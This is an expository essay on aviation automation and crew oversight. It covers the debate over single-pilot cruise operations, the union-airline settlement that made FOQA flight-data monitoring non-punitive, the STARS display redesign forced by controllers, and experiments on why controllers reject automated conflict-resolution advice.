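In 1981 the lack of fatal accidents from pilot incapacitation counted against the unions' case for a third crew member, but a healthy pilot had usually still been at the controls. Rutten and colleagues' report on single-pilot flight cites American accident data for the 1980s. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely in all 51 cases of incapacitation. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all of them on aircraft with one pilot. Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses, so the same illnesses might kill fewer people today. Still, the airlines' safety record in these cases is good evidence for keeping a second pilot.

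A second pilot can also notice subtle incapacitation. Surveyed pilots reported seeing it in another crew member about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. That figure is very rough, because the survey didn't define the term and the answers probably include simple exhaustion. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice it in a colleague. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of it. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would notice a problem much more slowly, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

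**Workload.** Researchers have now run the kind of simulator comparison that the Task Force refused ALPA in 1981, this time comparing one pilot with two. ALPA cites an experiment by NASA and the FAA in which 36 pilots flew seven scenarios, six of them abnormal, in a Boeing 737 simulator. Flying alone significantly increased their workload in the abnormal scenarios, and they made more errors. But Boeing designed that cockpit for two people, so the experiment can't show whether one person could manage a cockpit designed for one. In the European experiments, pilots flying alone found a normal cruise comfortable. Their workload could become high during a complicated failure, though this varied a lot between crews.

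**Boredom and fatigue.** Airlines once cited boredom as a reason not to have a third crew member. Boredom is now an argument against single-pilot flight, because a lone pilot has nobody to talk to. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

Pilots also fall asleep briefly when there are two in the cockpit. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots' unions, surveyed 7,200 pilots in summer 2026. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reported that 76.8% of them had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. Airbus could use the figure to argue that pilots need proper sleep in a bunk, and the unions could use it to argue against leaving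 a drowsy pilot alone.

**Looking out for traffic** was a main reason for the third crew member, but it is now a much weaker reason. Rutten and colleagues assumed that an eMCO aircraft would have a system that automatically steers it away from a collision.

A burning smell may be the only sign of a fire, and pilots can feel vibration or a change of pressure in their ears. A ground operator would miss these cues, but a lone pilot would still have them. The need for human senses is therefore a stronger argument against putting the co-pilot on the ground than against letting one pilot rest. However, a second person in the cockpit can also see that a colleague is sweating or has changed colour, and ask if anything is wrong.

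The loss of cross-checking is the most important difference from 1981. When the flight engineer left, the two pilots could still catch each other's mistakes, so the dispute was about how much a third person added. A pilot flying alone can only check their own work, and may repeat the original error when doing so. In the simulator, one lone pilot dealing with a passenger's medical emergency made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together. This was a single case, but it shows how an error can survive when nobody else is there to question it. Software might check predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for the rest of what a second pilot checks.

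Waking the other pilot was not a concern in 1981, because the flight engineer was awake and in the cockpit. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, a state called sleep inertia, so the procedure required the resting pilot to wait before taking part in decisions. Most of the simulator crews struggled to follow it, and they thought it especially unrealistic when the captain was the one waking up. They also found it hard to work as a team again.

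In one test, crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test doesn't cover the more worrying case of a fire waking them. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet would be worse, since people at that altitude typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

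Even going to the toilet becomes a problem, because the lone pilot cannot leave the seat during a two-and-a-half-hour shift and healthy pilots average a little over two hours between visits.

### What EASA concluded and did next

In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that eMCO is as safe as two-pilot flight. Rutten and colleagues also found several significant obstacles to flying a whole trip with one pilot.

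EASA did not conclude that eMCO is dangerous. Rutten and colleagues repeatedly could not judge a proposed safeguard because the manufacturers had not provided its details. The sleep experiment also had few participants. In a joint statement quoted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots' associations claimed that science now supported their concerns, but conceded that the study was "not a final verdict".

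Both decisions depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. The 1981 Task Force could not tell the safety records of two crew sizes apart, and approved the smaller one. EASA asked supporters of a smaller crew to show that it would be equally safe. They could not, and in 2025 that uncertainty counted in favour of keeping the second pilot. EASA's standard seems better here, because American airlines had years of experience flying large passenger jets with two pilots by 1981, and no airline has that experience with one.

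EASA had begun to back away from eMCO before the study was finished. It opened a rulemaking task on eMCO in December 2023 (EASA, *Terms of Reference*), but in January 2025 it moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It also narrowed the task to "smart cockpits", which have new systems to reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness.

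Interim results may have prompted this, but the agency's leadership had also changed. Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, drawing on a Politico report, noted that Patrick Ky, who ran the agency for ten years, had openly supported single-pilot flight. The agency became more cautious after Florian Guillermet took over in 2024.

EASA now plans to evaluate the new systems with two pilots on board before it considers removing one. This order is sensible because the second pilot can notice what an alertness monitor misses. But good results would also strengthen the case for removing that pilot. The ECA's president, Tanja Harter, has warned that the idea of flying solo in the cruise has not been abandoned.

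EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists 12 new rulemaking tasks, none of them about reducing crews. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA is also drafting rules for AI in aviation, while developers demonstrate systems that help pilots make decisions. These systems could help two-pilot crews, but they could also become part of the argument for single-pilot flight.

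### Congress and the unions' campaign

In 1981 ALPA threatened a national stoppage to get a review, but its recent campaign has relied on lobbying. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed an FAA bill containing Section 744, which a House committee had added without a hearing. The section would have set up a research programme to support cargo aircraft with one pilot or a remote pilot. ALPA asked for protests, and Congress received more than 5,000 messages in 48 hours. Legislators then removed the section from the final bill.

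ALPA credits the protests with blocking the programme, and the timing makes that plausible. Blocking it also prevented research that might have tested the union's safety claims, although Section 744 would have funded the development of single-pilot flight too.

ALPA's account of its own past is less reliable. It says it accepted a two-pilot crew on the 737 only after rigorous tests had proved this safe, but FAA World acknowledged that economics also played a large part.

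In June 2023 pilots' unions launched an international campaign called "Safety Starts with 2". Francis (2025) reported in *RCO Update*, an article for ALPA's magazine, that 190 House members and 35 senators had since signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. ALPA also said it had secured language in spending legislation against using federal money to advance reduced crews on airliners. When Airbus presented having only one pilot at the controls during cruise as a cure for fatigue, ALPA's lawyer Dave Semanchik replied that other countries should improve their rest rules instead.

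The unions also prepared to oppose eMCO at the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets global aviation standards. Supporters of eMCO didn't submit a paper. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, attributed this to the pilots' preparation, but EASA's conclusion a few months earlier had also left the supporters with much less to submit.

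## Flight recorders and the automatic checking of pilots

The disputes over the third and second seats were about machines that do a pilot's work, whereas flight-data monitoring only checks how the crew did it. The US government first required flight recorders in 1958, and investigators initially read them only after an accident. In the 1960s a few airlines also began to read data from ordinary flights, hoping to find problems before they caused a crash. American airlines were slow to adopt the practice, which is known in the US as flight operational quality assurance, or FOQA. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, about 33 foreign airlines had such programmes by then, but only four American ones did.

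### How the monitoring works

A modern airliner's sensors produce hundreds of measurements, such as altitude, throttle setting and the position of the landing gear. The crash recorder holds only about 25 hours of data, and frequently copying data from the older models wore them out. Airlines therefore usually add a second device, the quick access recorder. In the 1990s it held 100 to 200 hours of data, and mechanics removed its disk or card every 3 to 20 days and sent it to a central office.

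Software compares each flight with limits the airline has set for 40 to 80 kinds of event. It might flag a descent of more than 1,000 feet per minute on approach or a bank of more than 45 degrees, and put a bank of 60 degrees in a more serious category. Each breach of a limit is called an "exceedance".

Analysts then check whether the exceedance is real. At the U.S. airlines GAO studied, a team of airline pilots, most of them also union representatives, did most of this work. In one case the software flagged a landing for excessive rudder use. The team saw that a crosswind justified the rudder use and deleted the exceedance.

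The team also adds up exceedances by airport, aircraft type or month. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), the FAA's guidance for airlines, reports that these totals have proved more useful than the details of any single flight for finding the causes of recurring problems. This made the dispute easier to settle, because an airline can get much of the safety benefit without knowing who was flying.

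Sensors record what the aircraft did but not why, so after a serious event somebody may have to ask the crew. A pilot who expects to be punished has little reason to answer candidly.

Monitoring also took a small judgement away from pilots. Airlines used to rely on the pilot to say whether a landing had been hard enough to need an inspection, but now they could look up the force of the impact.

### What pilots and airlines feared

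Pilots feared that managers would use the data to discipline them, and that the FAA would use it to fine them or act against their licences. They also worried that journalists could obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, and that lawyers could demand it in lawsuits. Airline managers shared all of these worries except the one about discipline by managers. GAO interviewed the ten largest American passenger airlines and their pilots' unions, and concluded that concern about protecting the data was the main obstacle to FOQA.

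Pilots had complained about punishment long before FOQA. In 1981 some of them told McLucas and colleagues, a task force set up mainly to settle the size of cockpit crews, that the FAA enforced its safety rules too punitively. The task force urged the FAA to build more trust with crews, and recommended "serious consideration" of stronger immunity for pilots who report incidents and of protection against unwarranted disclosure of cockpit voice recordings.

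Those incident reports go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for the system but NASA runs it, so pilots don't report to the agency that can punish them. The FAA may not use a report for enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime, a rule still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* in February 2026. Under the terms in force in 1997, if the FAA learned of a violation in some other way, it would waive the penalty as long as the pilot had reported the violation within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver did not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or signs of incompetence.

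Cockpit voice recordings had even stronger protection by 1997. An FAA regulation barred the agency, without exceptions, from using them to fine pilots or act against their licences. Pilots' representatives wanted the same protection for FOQA data. The FAA's lawyers replied that the agency could not legally ignore data showing that an aircraft was unfit to fly or a pilot unqualified.

That objection is serious. When a pilot volunteers a mistake, immunity gets the FAA information it would probably never have received. A flight recorder captures the mistake whether or not the pilot wants to report it, so it is less obvious what the public gains from granting immunity. The best answer is that no American airline had to run a FOQA programme, and the unions could delay one by refusing to sign an agreement.

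Two courts in the 1990s ruled differently on whether to protect airline safety records in lawsuits over crashes. After a USAir crash at Charlotte in 1994, the airline tried to keep its internal safety documents out of the lawsuit. The judge refused because he thought airlines had strong reasons to audit themselves even without such protection, but he barred the plaintiffs from using the documents outside the case. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, another court gave qualified protection to reports that pilots had filed under a voluntary safety programme, because it saw a real risk that pilots would otherwise stop filing them.

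The two rulings can be reconciled. A company may go on auditing itself because it needs the results, but an individual pilot gains much less from describing his own error. FOQA falls between these cases because the company collects the data and the pilot explains them. As of 1997, GAO had found no lawsuit in which anyone had demanded FOQA data, but the American programmes were only about two years old.

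### The terms of the settlement

American airlines addressed pilots' fear of discipline by promising, in agreements with the pilots' unions, not to use the data to punish crew members. They also removed identifying details, usually within seven days. The software stored the flight number and the day of the month in a separate, restricted file. Three of the four airlines with programmes in 1997 destroyed the detailed data within 30 days and kept only the trends. Deletion protects pilots better than a promise does, because a later manager who wanted to break the promise would no longer have the detailed data.

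Until then, one person, whom the FAA calls the gatekeeper, can still connect a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union. Nobody can approach a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement, and the gatekeeper normally makes the contact. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes the gatekeeper as the only person who can see the date, flight number and other details that might identify a crew. The FAA recommends this arrangement but doesn't require it.

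The federal government helped the unions get these agreements. From 1995 the FAA ran a demonstration project that gave airlines free recorders once they had reached an agreement with their pilots' unions. In 1997 Alaska Airlines still had no equipment from the project because its agreement had come late, although it had obtained recorders through another FAA programme.

Protection from the FAA took longer. In February 1995 the agency's head promised in a letter not to use FOQA data for enforcement against participating airlines or their employees, but airlines and unions wanted a regulation. In July 2000 the FAA proposed one that would have banned "punitive" but allowed "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly, saying the exception would destroy the purpose of the programmes. Congress had already told the FAA to propose protection against enforcement for everything except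 criminal or deliberate acts.

The FAA gave way in its final rule, which it explained in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) and which became section 13.401 of Title 14 of the federal regulations. The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*, restrains only the FAA, so a pilot's protection from his own employer still depends on the union agreement.

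| Possible use of the data | What limits it | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline by the airline | Agreement with the pilots' union | Typically wilful misconduct or a serious violation of standard procedures |
| Enforcement by the FAA | Section 13.401 | Criminal or deliberate acts; programmes the FAA has not approved |
| Publication | Federal protection for voluntarily submitted safety data | Covers what the FAA holds, not what a court orders an airline to produce |
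| Lawsuits | In 1997, judges' decisions case by case | A judge could order disclosure |

The protection from enforcement also has limits. Airlines must give the FAA summary data, and the FAA said it would use the trends to decide where to send inspectors. If an inspector then sees a violation, the FAA can act on what the inspector saw. The FAA can also withdraw its approval of an airline's programme if the airline ignores a safety problem in its data. The airline can then keep running the programme, but it loses protection for later data.

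The FAA's order *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (updated 2022) addresses the fear of publicity.

Pilots without a union need a different arrangement. Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) describes a plan for corporate jets. Most of their operators had no unions, and the operators' personnel departments were unlikely to sign a formal agreement with a group of employees. Under the plan, an outside company would process the data and remove identifying details, and managers would normally see only combined results. The plan offers pilots anonymity but not a representative who can refuse a manager's request.

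### What the airlines found

One airline's data showed that its aircraft descended too fast significantly more often on the approach to one American runway than on approaches to others. The airline concluded that air traffic control was bringing aircraft in too high, which forced pilots to descend steeply. It took the data to the FAA, which modified the approach. In this case monitoring the pilots helped clear them, because the fault lay in the procedure they had to follow.

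Another airline found more exceedances when its pilots flew visually than when they flew on instruments, and its training managers reconsidered how much time to spend on each. But GAO did not report how often the same problems occurred before and after the airlines' changes, so its examples show that FOQA finds hazards but not how many accidents it prevents.

The estimates of savings don't show that FOQA prevents accidents either. An FAA contractor calculated that a programme covering 50 aircraft would cost about $759,000 a year and save $1.65 million, of which $1 million would come from engine maintenance, $486,000 from fuel and only $165,000 from safety. The contractor got the safety figure by assuming that FOQA would cut the cost of accidents by 1%. GAO could not verify the estimates. If they are roughly right, an airline of that size would make money from FOQA even if it never prevented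 a crash. With 15 aircraft, the programme would barely break even, and only with the assumed safety savings included.

### Cameras in locomotives and cockpits

American railways introduced cameras without comparable terms. In 2008 a Metrolink commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators found that the engineer had been texting. Metrolink installed cameras facing its engineers the following year. The engineers' union sued, but the cameras stayed. In 2015 Congress ordered inward-facing cameras for passenger locomotives, and the Federal Railroad Administration issued the detailed rule in 2023. The law forbids railways to use the recordings to retaliate against employees but expressly lets them check whether crews are following operating rules. A typical FOQA agreement, by contrast, protects a pilot who makes an ordinary mistake from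 discipline based on the recording.

The railway had a real problem, since a speed recorder cannot show that the driver is looking at a phone. Investigators make a similar argument for cameras in cockpits. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended them for airliners in 2000, but pilots' unions, including ALPA, have opposed them because they fear leaks, misuse and loss of privacy.

The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025 revived the argument over cockpit video. According to the preliminary report, both fuel switches moved to the cutoff position just after takeoff. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. Willie Walsh, a former pilot who headed IATA, the airlines' trade association, said afterwards that there was a strong case for video. A camera might well have shown whether someone moved the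 switches and, if so, who.

The FOQA settlement would be hard to extend to video. An airline can delete the flight number from a table of airspeeds and still learn a lot from it, but colleagues may recognise a pilot from a few seconds of film. Routine review of cockpit video would therefore depend much more on promises about who may watch it. The Safety Board mainly wants a recorder that investigators open only after a crash, which raises fewer problems. Pilots have some reason to doubt that its use would stay so limited, because flight-data recorders also began as a tool for investigating crashes.

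### Whether the terms won consent

Airlines and pilots' unions told the FAA that they would leave FOQA unless the agency turned its promise into a regulation. Nobody tested that threat, but twelve operators already had programmes when the final rule appeared in 2001, so a letter from the FAA and agreements with the unions had been enough to get them started. FOQA was still voluntary when the FAA's latest filing, *Supporting Statement A*, reported 57 operators with programmes and four more awaiting approval. When the FAA asked for public comments in early 2026, the only one came from ALPA, which supported the programme.

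Legal requirements would probably have brought flight-data monitoring to the larger American airlines anyway. The International Civil Aviation Organization made it a standard from January 2005 for aircraft above 27,000 kilograms, and European regulators adopted a matching requirement, although the United States kept its programme voluntary. But the international standard also required the monitoring to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. The Flight Safety Foundation's 1993 study counted about 25 airlines with such programmes, and a British study found about 70 in 2002, so many airlines had tried the arrangement before it became compulsory.

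The case for insurers is weaker. GAO expected safer airlines to pay lower premiums but did not estimate by how much, and the projected savings on fuel and engines already gave large airlines a reason to join.

Money and regulation can explain why airlines installed the recorders, but not why pilots agreed to help interpret the data. The manager of the FAA's demonstration project opposed a mandate in 1997, partly because he expected airlines and pilots to resist it and comply only minimally. The railway cameras suggest that he could have got the equipment installed without consent, but it would have been harder to get captains to explain a bad approach to someone who could fire them for it.

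## Air traffic controllers and automated advice

Air traffic controllers watch aircraft in flight and have to step in before anything goes wrong, whereas flight-data monitoring checks a pilot's work after landing. Between airports, controllers must keep any two aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A controller studies the radar display, predicts which pairs will break that limit, chooses a way to prevent it and instructs the pilots. Controllers call such a pair a conflict, and most conflicts have several safe solutions. If two aircraft are about to cross at the same height, the controller can turn either to pass behind or in front of the other, slow one down, or have one climb.

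Software can now help with all of this, and in simulators it can do nearly the whole job. *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) analyses a 2012 NASA experiment with four levels of automation. At the lowest level, close to normal practice at the time, a "conflict probe" predicted conflicts from flight plans, and controllers solved them by talking to pilots. At the second, controllers could try out a change on the screen and see at once whether it would cause another conflict. At the third, they could request a new route from the software and send it to some aircraft electronically. At the highest level, the software found conflicts, solved them within set limits and sent the instructions itself. Controllers supervised it, handled the cases it passed to them and could switch it off for particular aircraft.

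The software's solutions differed from the controllers'. At the lowest level of automation, controllers solved 83% of conflicts by changing an aircraft's altitude. At the highest level, where software and controllers shared the work, altitude changes fell to 19% and route changes rose to 75%. Controllers themselves had moved towards route changes, probably because sending a route electronically is easier than reading it out over the radio. But they still changed altitudes fairly often, while the software hardly ever did. The software was also set to wait until eight minutes before the predicted loss of separation. Controllers usually acted sooner, so they might reasonably wonder whether the software had detected the conflict.

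### STARS and its 98 problems

In the late 1990s, American controllers forced the redesign of a system that gave them no advice. The Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System, or STARS, was a new set of displays and computers for the airspace within about 50 miles of an airport. The FAA planned to add automated tools to it later. To save time, the FAA chose a product that controllers in other countries already used, and it gave Raytheon the contract in September 1996.

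When American controllers assessed STARS in 1997, they found 98 usability problems, according to Nextgov's *New air traffic control system highlights need to consider human factors* (2001). The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997) describes the main ones. STARS showed information in opaque windows that could hide aircraft. On the old equipment, controllers changed the brightness by turning a knob, without looking away from the traffic. Changing it on STARS required four keystrokes and a trackball. The old display drew a tail behind each aircraft to show where it had been, but STARS drew a few widely spaced dots.

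Some complaints were partly about habit. The old keyboard had its letters in alphabetical order, while the STARS keyboard was laid out like a personal computer's. But anyone could see that a window was covering an aircraft, whether or not they liked the old system.

The controllers raised these problems late because they had little chance to try the system earlier, not because they were obstinate. A member of their union had led the group that wrote the requirements, and controllers had helped choose the contractor. But after the FAA awarded the contract, union representatives had only an advisory role, and for about a year the agency did not ask controllers from a range of facilities to try the system. The FAA had allowed 25 months for development and testing that were estimated to take 32. It acknowledged in its 1995 plan that this schedule left no time for human factors design, the work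 of fitting equipment to the people who use it. The FAA later planned an evaluation of the original design but never carried it out.

Written requirements were a poor substitute for letting people use the equipment. The contract required the controller's shelf to have room for two pads of paper. The shelf had room, but only if the controller pushed the keyboard and trackball into an awkward position.

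Nextgov's *FAA works with controllers to solve unsafe STARS design* (1998) reported that Jane Garvey, the head of the FAA, soon told Congress the agency had learned the importance of involving controllers. Two months later, Nextgov's *FAA delays STARS rollout* (1998) reported a delay of at least nine months to fix potentially hazardous flaws that controllers and technicians had found.

### What the redesign cost

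In 1997 the auditors had an estimate for only one of the repairs, making the windows transparent, which would take two months and $1 million. The full list was much more expensive, partly because Raytheon's product closely tied the software that drew the screen to the software that calculated aircraft positions. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2002) explains that the FAA had Raytheon separate the two and then introduced STARS in stages. El Paso got the new displays, still running on the old computers, in December 1999, and Syracuse followed a month later.

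GAO also set out how the FAA's official plan changed.

| Plan approved | FAA facilities | First in use | Last in use | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | 172 | 1998 | 2005 | $0.94 billion |
| October 1999 | 188 | 2002 | 2008 | $1.40 billion |
| March 2002 | 74 | 2002 | 2005 | $1.33 billion |

The apparent recovery in the last row came after the FAA had cut the number of facilities by more than half. The cost per facility rose from about $5.5 million in the first plan to about $18 million in the third, although some of that is development cost, which doesn't depend on the number of facilities. The FAA also spent about $90.5 million on interim equipment because STARS was late. AIN's *stars wars* reports a higher estimate from the Inspector General, Kenneth Mead, of at least $1.7 billion for more than 160 facilities.

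The controllers' objections explain much of the increase. Mead (2001), in *Efforts to Develop and Deploy the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System*, attributed more than $270 million of the extra $462 million in the 1999 plan to human-factors changes. New code had grown from 120,000 lines to 415,000. But Raytheon was behind schedule before the full list of complaints emerged. It had missed a software deadline on 1 September 1997, after hiring developers too slowly and underestimating the work.

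The redesign was also hard to finish. When controllers checked the first version of the new displays in December 1998, they were still unhappy with 7 of the original 98 items and had found 10 new ones. Mead (1999), in *Air Traffic Control Modernization, Federal Aviation Administration*, warned that the FAA could not satisfy everyone and had to decide when "enough is enough". He wanted one person to be accountable for that decision. In August 2002, less than three months before controllers in Philadelphia were due to start using STARS for live traffic, GAO still counted five unsolved software problems in the most serious category and 68 in the next.

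Another American display programme, for the centres that handle traffic between airports, suggests that involving controllers earlier might have helped. In 1996 the FAA signed agreements with the controllers' union that required a scientific evaluation and set up a group to settle disputes. As of March 1999, the programme was on schedule. The comparison is imperfect because much of that programme's software came from an earlier project.

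The Defense Department was also buying STARS, and it accepted the system with only a minimal number of the controllers' changes. From June 2000 it used that version to manage traffic at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, so people at one military base, at least, could work with something close to the original design. Mead's reports do not compare error rates at Eglin with those anywhere else, and a busy civilian airport is a harder test. The controllers were right that STARS had dangerous flaws, but nobody established how many of the 98 items had to change before it was safe.

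### Controllers reject their own solutions

Even with a good display, a controller can understand automated advice and still prefer another solution. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, notes that several attempts to introduce advanced tools for solving conflicts between aircraft failed because controllers would not accept them. One explanation is that the software solves problems in an unfamiliar way. If so, controllers should accept "conformal" advisories, which match how each of them would have solved the conflict.

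*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports a test of this idea with 16 volunteer controllers from the control centre at Shannon in Ireland. The test was part of a European project called MUFASA. Twelve of the controllers worked on traffic between airports, three were finishing their training for that work and one worked in a tower. On average, they had only 2.5 years of experience.

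Building software that imitates each controller would have been very hard, so the researchers presented recorded human solutions as automated advice. In the first stage, controllers solved conflicts by hand, and each met the same conflict four times without being told it was a repeat. In the second stage, they met the conflict again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Sometimes it replayed their own earlier solution. At other times it gave another controller's solution, which the researchers had chosen because it was different but still safe. The experiment also varied how complex the traffic was and whether the machine needed the controller's consent or would act unless the controller stopped it.

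Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than other people's, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. That supports the idea that style matters. But they rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's summary of the project.

This result suggests that a rejection rate can overstate how often a tool's methods differ from those of controllers. Suppose that controllers reject 30% of the suggestions from a new tool. If they would reject 23.8% even from a tool that copied them, then at most 6.2 points, or about a fifth of the rejections, can come from a mismatch with their methods. Rewriting the software to imitate each controller could not remove the other four-fifths.

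More generally, if controllers reject a share *r* of a tool's advice and a share *b* of their own replayed solutions, a mismatch can explain at most *r* − *b*. It may explain less, since some of the tool's solutions could be worse. The baseline *b* includes every reason for rejecting a familiar solution, such as a change of mind, a misread display or dislike of being advised by anyone, so it doesn't measure prejudice against machines.

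The 23.8% figure is also less precise than it looks, partly because the 256 replays came from only 16 people. A later paper by the same researchers explains that some replays were averages of the patterns in a controller's four solutions rather than exact copies. The controller may never have chosen the averaged solution, so the true baseline could be lower.

### Why they might have done it

That later paper, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015), tested three possible reasons with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees and five experienced. Each participant again solved the same simulated conflict four times, this one between two aircraft crossing at right angles, with other scenarios in between to disguise the repetition.

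The first possible reason was that the controllers were inconsistent. In his thesis, Westin concluded that they were consistent about the broad plan but inconsistent about details such as the direction and exact angle of a turn. Seven of the 14 controllers consistently steered the aircraft they had chosen behind the other one, four steered it in front, and three did each twice. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller who always steers one aircraft behind the other could therefore reject a replay that turned the wrong aircraft, even though he had turned that aircraft himself a few weeks earlier.

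This is probably the best of the three explanations, though the experiment cannot show how many of the Shannon rejections it accounts for.

The researchers also tested whether controllers were biased against machines. They told the five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers rejected only one of 20 suggestions, which was too few rejections to compare the two sources. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own. Two respondents also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

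The Shannon group rejected 23.8% of their own solutions, while the Swedish group accepted nearly every solution, regardless of its source. Because groups differ this much, the rate at one control centre can't serve as the baseline for another. A company that wants to know why its staff reject a tool would have to measure how often the same people reject their own solutions on the same task.

The third test concerned how well the nine trainees could interpret the advice. All the displays showed a ring around the selected aircraft, with coloured zones marking the headings that would lead to a conflict. One version showed only the headings available at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed the whole range of speeds, so the trainee could work out where the conflicting aircraft was. Trainees found the fuller version more cluttered but said it made the reasons for a suggestion much easier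 to understand. They did not accept more advice with it than with the simpler version.

The trainees' rejection rates can be compared within a single group. They rejected 22.2% of the advice in their own style and 33.3% of other people's solutions. This comparison suggests that a mismatch of styles explains at most 11.1 percentage points, or a third, of the rejections of other people's solutions. However, each percentage is based on 18 suggestions, so the difference is only two suggestions, and it was not statistically significant.

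Westin and colleagues nevertheless said they had replicated the main result from Shannon. That claim is too strong, since chance could easily produce a difference of two. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), a paper on the same nine trainees, instead reports that conformity had no significant effect. Because the trainees are the same, this does not count as a second null result.

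### A machine that learns from controllers

By 2022 researchers could try to build the adviser that MUFASA had faked. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed results from 32. This group was much more experienced, averaging 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised a system that did the routine work and suggested a new heading when two aircraft were in conflict. The suggestions came from three sources: one matched to the individual controller, a machine-learning model trained on the group's solutions, and a model that searched for an efficient solution without learning from controllers. The researchers called the third source "optimal".

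The researchers wrote the individual advice themselves because each controller had supplied too few examples to train a reliable machine-learning model. They worked out each controller's habits from six attempts at each conflict. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it or how far apart they kept the two.

Controllers' preferences varied by scenario, so familiarity was not decisive. In one of the two Italian scenarios, controllers agreed more with the optimal advice than with the individual advice, which was based on their own habits, and rated the optimal advice as more like what they would have done. In one Swedish scenario, controllers preferred both the individual and the optimal advice to the group advice, and in the other they preferred the individual and group advice to the optimal.

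The most useful clue to how controllers responded was how much space a suggestion left between the aircraft. The optimal model aimed for about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, and controllers whose usual margin was close to the model's generally responded better to it. Adjusting only the margin to suit each controller might therefore achieve much of what fully imitating them would, and Westin and colleagues suggest testing this. The single adjustment would also be easier to inspect for safety.

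The experiment also varied transparency, meaning how much of the reasoning behind a suggestion the controller could see. The plainest version showed only the new heading. A second added the diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and a third also explained the solution in words, including its target distance. More explanation had no overall benefit, and if anything the responses got slightly worse. Controllers whose preferred distance was far from the machine's target tended to change its advice more when they could see that target.

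An explanation should help people spot advice they have reason to reject, and one that always increased acceptance would encourage automation bias. A manager who wants staff to follow the tool might still see an explanation that doesn't increase acceptance as a failure. These experiments measured whether controllers agreed with the advice, but did not measure whether they were right to do so.

Conformal advice has the same problem. A system that copies a controller will also copy the controller's mistakes, and Westin warns that controllers can come to trust personalised advice regardless of how well the system performs. In 2015 he and his colleagues had proposed using conformal advice when a tool is new, then gradually moving towards better solutions as controllers come to trust it. That might make a good tool easier to introduce, but controllers would be relying on the later advice because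 of trust they developed in a different kind, so they should at least know when the change begins.

Personalized advice could also make teamwork harder. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, so each needs to understand what the other is doing. Training makes their methods more alike for this reason.

### What a few minutes in a simulator leave out

Each scenario in the 2022 study represented five minutes of traffic, played at double speed, and contained one planned conflict. The experiment was too short for controllers to get bored, lose skill or learn from months of use where the software tended to fail, which are the conditions in which Bainbridge expected trouble. The controllers also saw the same two scenarios nine times each in the main experiment, although the researchers varied the order.

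MUFASA and the 2015 follow-up did not let controllers change an aircraft's altitude, which is how NASA's participants had resolved 83% of conflicts when they worked by voice. The researchers therefore replayed each controller's "own style" without what may have been their favourite method. The 2022 study let controllers change altitude, but the machine's advice still consisted only of headings.

In 2015 the researchers also told participants that every suggestion would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. Participants could therefore reasonably accept a suggestion they mildly disliked, which may help explain why the experienced Swedes rejected only one. A working controller has no such guarantee and must check whether the advice is safe, often with little time. Rejecting an unfamiliar solution may be sensible even if it would have worked, because the controller can verify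 a familiar one faster.

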